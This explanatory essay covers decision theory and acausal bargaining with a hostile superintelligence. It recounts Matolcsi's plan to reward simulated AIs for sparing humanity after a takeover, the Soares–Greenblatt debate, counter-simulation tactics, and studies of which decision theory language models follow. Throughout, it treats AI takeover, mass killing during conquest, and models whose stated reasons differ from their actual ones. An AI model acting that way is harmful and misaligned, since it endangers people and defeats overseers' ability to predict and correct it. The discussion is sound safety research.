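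*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post, argued that an agent could resist such influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other party. Its author announced a potentially fatal flaw within days and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

An AI has little reason to avoid learning about an offer it would gladly accept, but it might race to commit to a price first. In the earlier bargaining example, any price between 9 and 20 planets would benefit both sides. If the AI has bound itself to refuse anything below 19 and the humans have bound themselves to offer no more than 10, there is no deal, even though neither side has threatened the other.

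### Games in which one player can simulate the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when simulation costs something and both sides know it is possible. In its main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and keeps her money.

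Now suppose that Alice can spend 7,000 dollars to find out what the AI will do. If she always did so, Bobble would always have the AI cooperate, and then she could save the 7,000 by trusting it blindly. In the equilibrium with trade, Bobble makes the AI defect 7% of the time. Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. The figures balance as follows:

- Alice expects 0.93 × 25,000 − 7,000 = 16,250 dollars if she simulates, and 0.93 × 25,000 − 0.07 × 100,000 = 16,250 if she doesn't.
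- Bobble gets 25,000 dollars if the AI cooperates, and expects (1/6) × 150,000 = 25,000 if it defects.

Both sides do better with simulation than without it. If its cost fell to 1,000 dollars, Alice would simulate no more often, but Bobble would make the AI defect only 1% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, except in some games with ties, simulation makes an equilibrium like this possible whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In other games, simulation can do harm. The simulated player never benefits in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and both players can lose if cooperation depends on privacy. In one example, a business partner who could simulate the other's choice of password would steal the profits, so the other refuses to start the business.

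Simulation can also give leverage to the player being simulated. In this game, the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | Simulated player chooses Left | Simulated player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator chooses Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for the simulated player whatever the simulator does. The simulator therefore chooses Down and gets 2. But if the simulator is sure to simulate the other player before choosing, the simulated player does better by choosing Right. The simulator then responds with Up and gets only 1. The simulated player's payoff rises from 1 to 2.

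These results assume that the simulator responds to what it learns in whatever way is then best for it. Such a simulator wouldn't go to the trouble of torturing Dr. Evil's duplicate or give away 10 planets after winning a war. The theorems therefore don't directly cover simulators that can bind themselves to threats or offers, and Kovařík and colleagues list this as a limitation.

They also assume that simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, and much of the benefit of simulation disappears. In its version of the trust game, Alice and Bob each gain 20,000 dollars if Bob's robot cooperates, and Alice loses 100,000 if it defects. Simulation costs her 2,000 and shows only the robot's probability of cooperating. Once she has paid for it,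 she will trust any robot that cooperates more than about 83% of the time (100/120), so Bob has no reason to build a more reliable one. At that rate Alice can't earn back her 2,000 dollars, so she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she doesn't trust the robot with her money.

Alice can recover some leverage if she can also trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust earns her and Bob 10,000 dollars each if the robot cooperates, and costs her only 25,000 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only when the robot cooperates more than about 88% of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he builds a robot that cooperates that often, and both can profit if simulation is cheap enough. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that deciding whether simulation can benefit both players is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every game.

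An AI could not exploit the humans' offer in the sparing case by randomising, because the humans reward each copy for what that copy does. If the AI spared humanity 90% of the time, it would get 90% of the reward and make 90% of the sacrifice, so it would do better to spare humanity every time. But if humans gave the full reward to any AI that was at least 95% likely to spare them, the AI would spare them 95% of the time and take everything the other 5%.

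### Building an agent that ignores such deals

An AI's designers might want it to ignore distant simulators. One method is to switch the AI on only if a random device gives a certain result, and to make it value only the difference that being switched on makes. Suppose a distant civilisation, which can't observe the device, makes paperclips for AIs of this type, hoping for something in return. The civilisation makes the same number whatever the device does, so the paperclips don't count towards what the AI values, and the AI has no reason to reciprocate.

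This doesn't work against anyone who knows whether the AI is on. If the AI is in a simulation, so is the device, and the simulators can see the device's result. The humans in the sparing case also know they switched the AI on.

Another method is to make the AI value only what happens in a universe that obeys the known laws of physics and will last for trillions of years. A simulation that met this standard would be as good as a real universe. But an AI in a cruder simulation would behave incompetently, because it would dismiss even the clearest signs that it was simulated as a fluke. A milder version multiplies the value of each outcome by a factor r, which is close to 1 for realistic worlds and much lower for obvious simulations. If the AI's actions can't change r, this has the same effect as lowering its prior probability for simulated worlds. Designers would also need to limit how much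 the AI can value any outcome, or a simulator could overcome a low r by promising more.

In the sparing case, the planets that humans offer are real and belong to a universe with ordinary physics, so the offer still works if the AI discounts only simulated planets. To block it, the designers would have to make the AI discount every history in which it is itself a copy. With r = 0.01 for those histories, humans would have to offer more than 900 planets to save one. The designers would then have protected the AI from hostile simulators, but humans would have lost their own leverage over it.

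## Could a surviving civilisation buy mercy from a hostile AI by simulating it?

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed deterring a rogue AI by promising to simulate it later. David Matolcsi defended a later version of the plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), presenting it as a purchase. People in histories where humanity keeps control would compensate the AI for sparing people in histories where humanity loses control. Despite the title, Matolcsi says in a footnote that the plan contains no clever trick.

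He was answering Nate Soares, who had argued against the hope that an AI with a good decision theory would leave humans a few stars out of general cooperativeness. Soares thinks an AI that wants paperclips (the usual stand-in for a goal humans don't share) cooperates only when it expects to end up with more paperclips. Suppose humans ask a victorious AI for half the universe, and promise to simulate the AI there and give the copies 1% of the universe. The AI would end up with 51% by accepting and 100% by refusing, so it refuses. Soares also saw no particular reason for the AI to expect its simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than, say, the building of giant gold obelisks.

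Matolcsi agrees that asking for half the universe would fail. He proposes asking the AI for one planet and giving it more than one in return, in histories where humans won without its help. He also thinks an AI that wondered who might be simulating Earth as it was just before a takeover would soon think of humanity's descendants. He published the post partly so that such an AI could read it and learn that some people really intended to keep their side of the deal.

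### The terms of the offer

The plan assumes that humanity builds a superintelligence that shares human goals and then settles a large part of the universe. Humanity's descendants simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations must fool an AI that is just smart enough to take over the world but hasn't yet built much smarter successors. If software isn't convincing enough, the descendants could set aside real planets, surround them with fake stars, and let life evolve there while tiny robots keep watch.

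The humans running the simulation will reveal themselves and give 10 real planets to a simulated AI that takes over, provided it meets their conditions. It must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes smart or well informed enough to discover whether it is in a simulation. If it harms people or investigates first, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

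The early commitment matters because a real AI that complies is free to conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will increasingly doubt that anyone would simulate so much space just for it. By committing early, it makes itself unable to go back on the deal once it is confident that it is real.

Matolcsi would vary the reward according to how the AI treated humans. He would reduce the 10 planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it 2 if some humans survived permanently in freedom. He would also give it 2 if it killed everyone but ran their uploaded minds in a virtual world, provided that the copies were conscious. He would add up to 10 for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants accepted and people in 2024 would have approved of. If an AI could have schemed but let humans train it to share their goals, he would restore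 its original version from a saved copy and reward it at least as much as an AI that handed power over after a takeover, because otherwise the plan would give AIs an incentive to rebel.

Soares objected that even a cooperative AI would need an exact description of what humans want, which nobody knows how to write. Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to predict what its simulators would reward, much as it predicted what would earn approval in training. That seems a fair answer for a simple request, such as leaving people alone, but it would be much weaker if humans asked the AI to build an ideal society.

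Matolcsi wouldn't give planets to an AI that wanted to commit atrocities on them, but he would look for a substitute. If an AI loved fox hunting, for instance, he might offer it 30 planets instead of 10 on condition that the foxes were robots that couldn't suffer. The plan could fail with a permanently miserable AI, because Matolcsi thinks it would be wrong to create one even in a simulation. If the AI knew this, it could conclude that it was real and kill everyone.

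### What the AI would make of the terms

Each simulated AI that complies receives 10 planets, so the total grows with the number of simulations. With 1,000 copies, the total is 10,000 planets, compared with 10 for a single copy. The table shows how likely a human victory must have been for the AI to accept, assuming it cares about all its copies' planets and gives up one planet by sparing humanity.

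| How the AI decides | Chance of human victory needed, with 1,000 copies paid 10 planets each |
|---|---|
| UDT | about 1 in 10,000 |
| CDT with thirding | about 1 in 10,000 |
| CDT with halfing | 1 in 11 |
| EDT with halfing | about 1 in 10,000 |
| EDT with thirding | about 1 in 10 million |

Matolcsi would rather give 10 planets to each of a million simulated copies of the AI than 10 million planets to one copy. Soares and others object in the comments that the number of simulations doesn't matter, which is true for UDT. Matolcsi answers that the first AI to take over might not be an ideal reasoner, so it may help if the AI also thinks it is probably in a simulation.

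Whether dividing the payment helps depends on how the AI falls short of the ideal. Dividing it makes no difference to a thirding CDT agent, and a halfing CDT agent would much prefer the single large payment. Division would help with an AI that ignores any possibility it considers unlikely, or with a thirding EDT agent, which counts its copies twice.

### How much weight do the survivors carry?

Soares's main objection is about how many surviving humans there are to reward the AI. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps splitting into "Everett branches", each with a weight that works much like a probability. If humans survive in some branches and lose in others, the survivors' offers count only in proportion to the weight of the branches where they survive.

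A person's confidence that humanity will succeed can differ from the weight of the branches in which it does. Someone who doesn't know the billionth digit of pi might give a 50% chance to its being even, but the digit is the same in every branch. Similarly, Soares thinks someone could reasonably give humanity a 20% chance even if nearly every branch from here ends the same way. If humanity needed 75 even-odds quantum events to all go its way, the survivors would have a weight of 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². Soares calculates that they would struggle to buy the losers a single star even if they gave up everything they had.

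Matolcsi asks why the surviving civilisation must have split from ours so recently. A human civilisation that diverged 200 years ago might have handled AI much better, and it could still make the offer. Soares replies that survivors from a recent split would remember the people who died and want to save them, but almost no such survivors exist. Survivors from an older split may be more common, but they would have many more lost populations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

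Ryan Greenblatt, another participant in the thread, joined Matolcsi in disputing the figure of 75. Suppose that the risk of an AI takeover would be 1 in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. Quantum events could have determined which child his parents conceived, so a small amount of quantum luck can change the risk by about 1 in 10 billion, which is far more than 1 in 4 × 10²². Even a chance illness that kept him from working for a week might change it by 1 in 10 trillion. Matolcsi adds that if the outcome were really as fixed as Soares suggests, Soares would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

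Soares answers that he doesn't know which way the outcome is fixed, and that he works for the sake of the worlds where his choices matter. He still guesses that saving a doomed Earth today would take more than 75 lucky events, but says he hasn't thought about it in detail. If the events started 50 years ago, he thinks 75 would very likely be enough, because different people would be born.

The offer can still work when the survivors' branches have a small weight, provided that the AI gives up very little. If those branches have a billionth of the weight of the branches where humans lost, the survivors must give up more than a billion planets to save one, which a civilisation spread across many galaxies could do. But if sparing humanity takes a hundred-millionth of the AI's universe, they can't compensate it even with everything they own. Matolcsi concedes that a weight of one in a billion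 would make it hard to compensate the AI for a year's delay in its expansion.

### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt argues that the relevant chance of avoiding takeover is the one people assign before they know how hard the problem is. He imagines three planets that each face an independent 50% chance of AI takeover. Their inhabitants agree that any planet that survives will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on persuading the AIs that took over the other planets to spare the people there. At least one planet survives with probability 7/8, so the agreement cuts each population's risk of extinction from 1/2 to 1/8, provided that the AIs accept the offer. An updateless survivor would keep the agreement even after learning that it had avoided takeover.

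Soares thinks that competent civilisations would see no reason to include us in their mutual insurance. He compares us to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour and wants to share other people's cancer insurance. If the smoker says that everyone would have agreed to insure him before knowing who smoked, the others can answer that they don't smoke. Greenblatt replies that UDT was meant to deal with exactly this situation. An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging even when the coin is a digit of pi that it could look up.

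Soares thinks the comparison fails because a civilisation's competence is inseparable from its ability to reason, so it can't ignore how competent it is and still reason about the deal. Another commenter answers that the party to the deal would be the superintelligence the civilisation eventually builds, which could reason well without using facts about its makers' competence. This may be right, but nobody has a settled account of which conclusions an updateless agent should set aside, and the deal could look excellent or terrible depending on which ones it does.

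The risks to different civilisations may also be correlated. If aligning an AI is so hard that almost every civilisation fails, adding more civilisations to the pool does little good. Greenblatt guesses that even in a bad case, more than 1 in 1,000 civilisations that now look about as competent as ours would survive, and that these would easily have enough resources to bargain for the rest.

### Too many possible AIs

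The survivors also don't know which AI defeated their counterparts. Soares points out that one might want paperclips, another gold obelisks, and so on, and the survivors can't give them all what they want.

The survivors can pick one kind of AI at random to simulate and reward. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely kinds. A paperclip AI that spares humanity then has a 0.0001 chance of receiving the 10 planets and a 0.0009 chance of being the real winner. By sparing humanity, it gains an expected 0.001 planets and gives up an expected 0.0009, the same ratio of 10 to 9 as before. Dividing the AIs into more kinds shrinks both numbers by the same factor.

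This works only if the survivors simulate each kind of AI about as often as it arises in reality. Soares doubted that they could, and compared the task to working out the exact positions of gas particles that were once squeezed into a corner of a box. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement, but very hard to pick out the few that could have come from that corner. If most of the AIs the survivors simulated never arise in reality, very few of the resources would go to the ones that do.

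Matolcsi answered that the AI has the same difficulty. Even if it knows its own code in detail, that knowledge gives it no reason to think it is real if it can't tell whether such code arises more often in reality or in simulations. Suppose humans win in half of all branches and run two simulations in each branch they win. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so the AI should assign a 2/3 probability to being simulated, even if it knows details such as its maker's eye colour.

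He offered Soares a $100 bet on whether a panel of judges would side with him. Soares conceded while they were working out the terms in private. He accepted that the survivors' uncertainty about which AIs exist needn't prevent the trade, and that AIs should accept the offer if they can't tell real cases from simulated ones.

One commenter thought Soares had conceded too much. A perfect reasoner would expect most simulations to differ slightly from anything that happens in reality, and would conclude that it was real if it noticed no such difference. Soares agreed that this could make a superintelligence hard to fool in practice. But survivors could avoid the problem by hiding from a real alien civilisation until it built a hostile AI, and then rewarding or refusing that AI.

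Soares took this as support for his own framing. Survivors wouldn't need to hide. They could just announce that they will buy preserved members of any species an AI has wiped out, which would give AIs a reason to keep copies of their victims' minds. Whoever bought humanity might be kind, but might also have alien purposes. Matolcsi still wants survivors to run simulations too, because the simulations could protect people from an AI that finds no friendly aliens within reach.

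### Counter-simulations and rival bids

Lucius Bushnaq points out in the comments on Matolcsi's post that an AI that has conquered the universe could also run simulations of the moment just after a takeover, and tell its copies to keep taking everything. If it nearly always wins, it can run far more simulations than the humans can.

In the sparing case, humans run an expected 100 copies. A victorious AI could make the human-run copies only 1% of all the AIs facing the choice by running about 11,000 copies of its own, but this alone wouldn't help it. A thirding CDT agent would then expect to gain only 0.0001 planet by sparing humanity, but its credence in being the real AI would also fall, reducing its expected loss to 0.00009 planet. The ratio of gain to loss would still be 10 to 9, so the agent would still spare humanity.

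The tactic backfires for a halfer. Without counter-simulations, a halfing CDT agent takes everything because it has a 0.9 credence in being the real winner. Adding them makes it divide that 0.9 among 11,000 AIs, so its expected loss from sparing humanity falls from 0.9 planets to about 0.00008. This is less than the expected gain, which stays at 0.001, so the agent accepts the offer.

To compete with the humans, the AI has to reward the copies that take everything. Against a thirding CDT agent, a total reward of just over 0.11 of a planet would be enough in the sparing case. The humans could respond by offering more, but they would need to add 9 planets for every planet the AI added. Matolcsi thinks they would still win, because many people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would have no reason to give up that many.

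The AI's reward also has to be something a copy cares about. If the copies want only paperclips, a copy gains nothing from receiving a planet that the victorious AI would have filled with paperclips anyway. The victorious AI would have to leave the planet unused whenever a copy spared humanity, which wastes something it values.

A CDT agent that has won and knows it is real has no reason to run counter-simulations, because its earlier self has already made the choice and simulating that choice now only uses up resources. An updateful EDT agent in the same position has no reason to either. Before it decides, it may see a plan to run them as good news, but it would have to bind itself then to carry the plan out. An updateless AI can refuse any offer that is bad ex ante and has no reason to spoil one that is good.

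Bushnaq himself doubts that an arms race of simulations would happen, for much the same reason. He thinks ordinary bargaining would determine the outcome. If Alice would win a fight over a pie with probability 1 − p, Bob can expect a share roughly proportional to p, and simulating Alice afterwards won't get him more. Humanity's share might keep people alive for a billion years, or for only one year. In the sparing case, humans with a 10% chance of winning who offered everything they had could get at most a ninth of the AI's universe in return.

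Greenblatt replies that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources would probably be enough to stop an AI from killing people, and he guesses that naturally evolved species will control about half of all resources. So Bushnaq's limit rules out buying half the universe but could leave enough to buy a planet.

Other bidders might still want that planet for something else. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip AI turns one of its own into staples. Matolcsi expects few such bids to succeed, because an AI that values all planets equally has no special reason to want Earth, whereas humans do. He also considers whether crows might have evolved to rule the universe, in which case their descendants might simulate us to see how we treat crows. He thinks those descendants would have less reason than ours to set up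 such a test, because crows never worried about what humans would do to their families.

### The cost of delay and deception

The AI may give up much more than one planet by sparing Earth. Its fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, leaving the planet uninhabitable. Building its factories elsewhere would delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, which is far more than 10 planets.

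Three galaxies, though, are only about 1 part in 5 billion of everything reachable. Competition from expanding aliens could increase the loss from delay, and Matolcsi puts the upper limit at 1 part in 100 million per year. If humans had a 10% chance of winning, the AI would need more than 9 parts in 100 million to accept a year's delay at that upper limit. Matolcsi thinks people would readily give 1 part in 10 million, which is just enough.

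The delay could also be dangerous for the AI because, as the commenter habryka notes, another year gives someone else time to build a rival. Matolcsi concedes that the offer might not prevent mass killing during the takeover. An AI in a hurry might use nuclear weapons on the United States if that helped it win, because winning would matter more to it than a few of its promised planets. It would have less reason to hunt down everyone in Argentina after it had won.

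Greenblatt adds that an AI makes its highest-stakes choices early, when it may not be able to predict what distant humans will do. If those humans know that its early acts don't depend on what they do, they have no reason to reward those acts. Even so, in 2024 he doubted that a takeover would more likely than not kill everyone. The dispute continued to influence later work, including his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025) and *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), both of which link to Matolcsi's post.

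Habryka also warns that fooling young superintelligences could provoke retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi denies that he is fooling anyone, since he offers AIs deals that leave them better off. This is true of the basic plan, but some of his additions are harder to defend. He suggests simulating unusually incompetent humans so that an AI will suspect that humans elsewhere did better, and placing simulated Earths in small universes so that it will suspect the real universe is much larger. He also considers tampering with a simulated AI's thinking to make it underestimate humanity's chances, so that a real AI couldn't trust its own estimate. He is unsure whether tampering would be ethical, and it would also undermine the claim that the AI is making a fair and informed bargain.

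### Why would the survivors pay?

If both sides only count planets, the deal is bad for humans. In the sparing case, they have a 0.1 chance of giving away 10 planets and a 0.9 chance of saving one, so they expect to lose the 0.1 planet that the AI expects to gain. An updateless human would agree only if they valued keeping people alive on Earth more than about 1.11 planets elsewhere, as most people surely do. But Matolcsi grants that it is a bad deal for a *total utilitarian*, someone who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare and would count Earth as one more planet.

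Soares suspects that surviving humans would find better uses for the planets. He guesses that one large universe is worth more than two that are each half its size, because people who can meet have more fun than people who can't. Matolcsi replies that not everyone has to agree. If the survivors divided the universe equally among everyone now alive, 80 people could together provide a hundred-millionth of it. He is also annoyed by people who warn parents that AI will kill their children but wouldn't spend a billionth of the future's resources to prevent it.

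Habryka asks why survivors wouldn't simulate more Earths where everyone lives instead. Soares likewise suggests that rescuing people inside simulations might take fewer resources than compensating a distant AI. These plans would create happy lives, but they wouldn't stop an AI from killing the people in front of it. Greenblatt thinks people with ordinary moral views care mainly about what happens in the real world, which Matolcsi's plan is designed to change.

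A CDT human has a good reason to make the promise today, because an AI that later reads it may spare people. But once humans have won, keeping the promise can't cause anything to happen in histories where they lost. A CDT survivor who is sure that nobody is testing her will therefore break the promise and keep the 10 planets. An EDT survivor will do the same if she gives no weight to other histories. If she thinks those histories are real and cares about the people in them, she has a reason to keep the promise, because doing so is evidence that survivors like her keep it and that AIs therefore have reason to trust them. A UDT survivor keeps the promise if she would have wanted to before she knew who won.

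Matolcsi wanted to commit himself to the trade in advance because he worried that his motives might change. He is afraid now that AI will kill everyone he loves, so the trade seems obviously worthwhile to him. A million years after a happy outcome, he might no longer feel that way and might decide that he had been a total utilitarian all along.

In the comments on the post, Buck Shlegeris advised Matolcsi against promising to take part in such a deal. Shlegeris thinks bargaining with distant parties could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands, so people should commit only to considering the argument carefully later. Matolcsi agreed that a blanket promise would be unwise, but he feared that his future self would keep considering the argument until he found a reason not to go through with the deal.

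Wei Dai objected that no real commitment is possible, because nothing people do today can bind their successors. He compared Matolcsi to a child who shouts at his future self to spend all his money on comic books and action figures. The adult would ignore him. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well keep the promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. Dai answered that a rich adult hardly notices such a sum because he has little left to buy, but a future utilitarian might value every extra planet as much as the first.

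Anthony DiGiovanni agreed with Dai but was puzzled to hear this from someone who endorsed UDT. He asked why Dai expected his future self to keep following UDT even when that self would rather not. Dai answered that he no longer fully endorsed UDT. He said that if his future self follows something like it, he will do so because he thinks it right at the time, not because an earlier self told him to.

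An AI that reads this exchange can't be certain that anyone will deliver what was offered. One commenter suggests that it might accept even if it put the chance at 50%, though the offer would then have to be twice as large. Matolcsi eventually settled for a weaker promise. He says that if humans win and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know, and that unless a serious new objection has appeared, he will argue for the plan and devote a significant part of his own resources to it.

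## Which decision theory would an actual AI system follow?

Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over could well reason causally, but Habryka doubts it. Whether the survivors' offer works depends heavily on who is right. A CDT agent that is sure it is real takes everything, whereas a UDT agent may spare humanity even then.

Developers train today's AI systems on text and then reward them for good results. A system's way of making decisions is a by-product of this training, and developers don't program it to follow any of these theories.

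### What reward teaches a learner

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what simple *value-based* learners do when someone can predict them. Such a learner keeps an estimate of each act's reward. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner will one-box, but not what it will do in a particular round. The predictor puts 10 units in the opaque box with probability p, and the clear box always contains 5. One-boxing brings 10p on average and two-boxing brings 10p + 5. The learner finds that two-boxing brings 5 more whatever p is, so it two-boxes more and more often. It ends up with 5 units a round, although a learner that always one-boxed would get 10.

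Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem that explains this. If a learner comes to choose only the acts with the highest estimates, and its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on, then any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in this version of Newcomb's problem, so a learner that settles on a policy will two-box, as a CDT agent would.

The theorem allows one-boxing in some conditions. A learner that stops experimenting early may never find out that two-boxing pays more, so it could one-box forever. If the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise in a way that surprises it, rounds of one-boxing do pay more, and an ordinary learner will discover this. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, had earlier reported that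 unmodified learning algorithms end up maximising expected utility in Newcomb's problem, the principle Nozick associated with one-boxing.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death, who can predict his policy, goes to the same one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated act can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching between the cities.

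If an AI could learn from many repetitions of the sparing case, with each real AI and each copy counting as one round, it would learn to spare humanity. For every 9 rounds in which it lost a planet by sparing humanity, there would be 1,000 in which it gained 0.01 planet, an average gain of about 0.001 planet a round. A thirding CDT agent makes the same calculation. In reality, no AI gets to practise conquering a planet, so its choice would depend on how it generalised from other training.

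The decision theory an AI follows also depends on the source of its reward. Oesterheld (2019) considers an AI that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected value. The AI and the overseer each use a decision theory, and the situation determines which of the two theories governs what the AI does. For example, if the overseer scores acts by their causal effects, an AI that reasons evidentially could learn to two-box because that gets the higher score.

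### What language models answer

Developers mostly don't train language models with the simple methods that Bell and colleagues studied, so researchers have also questioned the models directly. The main set of questions began as a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, and is now part of the Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench). According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DTBench has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about situations where an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents will do. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands the situation. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

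The best models now understand such problems very well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. Earlier tests on the 2024 dataset also found that more capable models tended to favour EDT over CDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7.

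This doesn't show that capable models are updateful EDT agents, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the attitude questions. Emery Cooper, who helped make DTBench, sorted the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, and updateful EDT differs from both FDT and updateless EDT on only 2. A high EDT score is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI would still act on its prior after learning that it had won.

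Another 16 of the departures came from questions that Cooper calls "confounded". In one example, from the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which the benchmark counts as the CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same.

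Some models choose neither CDT nor EDT when asked to name the correct theory. The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

Models also seem to favour thirding in Sleeping Beauty. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found that the major models agreed on both thirding and one-boxing. Thirding would bring back the double counting in a model that also followed updateful EDT and cared about its copies, but it would make no difference in a model that followed UDT.

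### Training can change the answers

The experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how training could push a model towards CDT. The researchers trained it in Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

For each prompt, the training method collected 16 responses and scored each one by how well its choice would do, on average, against the other 15. It then reinforced responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. If 12 responses cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperator scores 7/15 (about 0.47), each defector scores 1.6, and the average is 0.75. Training therefore encourages defection, even though every response would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

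The training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Before training, Kimi never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but afterwards it agreed 18 times.

The researchers chose a very simple setting so that they could produce the effect with few resources. They think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on games like these. Ordinary training with several agents might exert a similar but weaker pressure, perhaps for much longer. A developer might easily reverse the effect with other training.

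Training for an apparently unrelated trait can also change a model's answers. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to avoid gambling with resources. They hope humans could afford to pay such an AI to cooperate, because it would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of a fortune. Agreement with EDT fell somewhat in all four models, and agreement with CDT rose in three. Dhoot and colleagues think this shift suits risk aversion, because an agent that treats its choice as evidence about many copies may stop worrying about risk when the copies' gambles are independent.

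Both results count against assuming that AIs will converge on EDT or FDT as they become more capable. They show that models' answers can change, but not how much their behavior in unfamiliar situations changes along with those answers.

### Answers and conduct

A model may endorse one-boxing because people who write about decision theory online often do, so its endorsement wouldn't show that it reasons this way when nobody mentions a famous puzzle. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab warns that the reasons an AI gives may not be its actual reasons. His pilot tests suggested that models cooperate with a twin less often than they one-box, although the two problems have much the same structure.

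Researchers have begun to look for such gaps more systematically. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking a model for both probabilities and decisions, then testing whether they are consistent. This approach could show whether a model that gives the thirder answer also bets like a thirder. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies usually told models how to act, which makes it hard to separate a model's own preferences from its tendency to follow instructions.

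Kundu and colleagues came closer to testing behavior by having nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected 10 choices at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | What it did as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated by somewhere between 60% and 80% |
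| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level, even 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then fell back to never cooperating |
| GPT-4o | Chose more or less at random, cooperating slightly more often as similarity rose |

The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as a CDT agent would. Others treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated expected payoffs from it. They mostly cooperated to get a better result for themselves and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players.

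The models also responded to cues other than real similarity. Some cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise. A simulator could perhaps sway such a model just by claiming to have an accurate copy of it, whereas an ideal EDT or FDT agent would need some reason to believe the claim.

These experiments make it harder to assume that the first AI to take over will follow CDT, but they don't rule it out. Models already differ in how they behave at 100% similarity, and a model that cooperates with a twin in a test gives up far less than a planet.

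### Could a capable AI keep a bad decision theory?

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argued that an AI clever enough to take over might still fail to notice or correct a weakness in its decision theory. His "Achilles Heel hypothesis" is that even a superintelligent system could keep a way of reasoning that leads it to make obviously bad choices in rare situations. Designers or training could introduce the weakness, and it could last because it does little harm in ordinary use.

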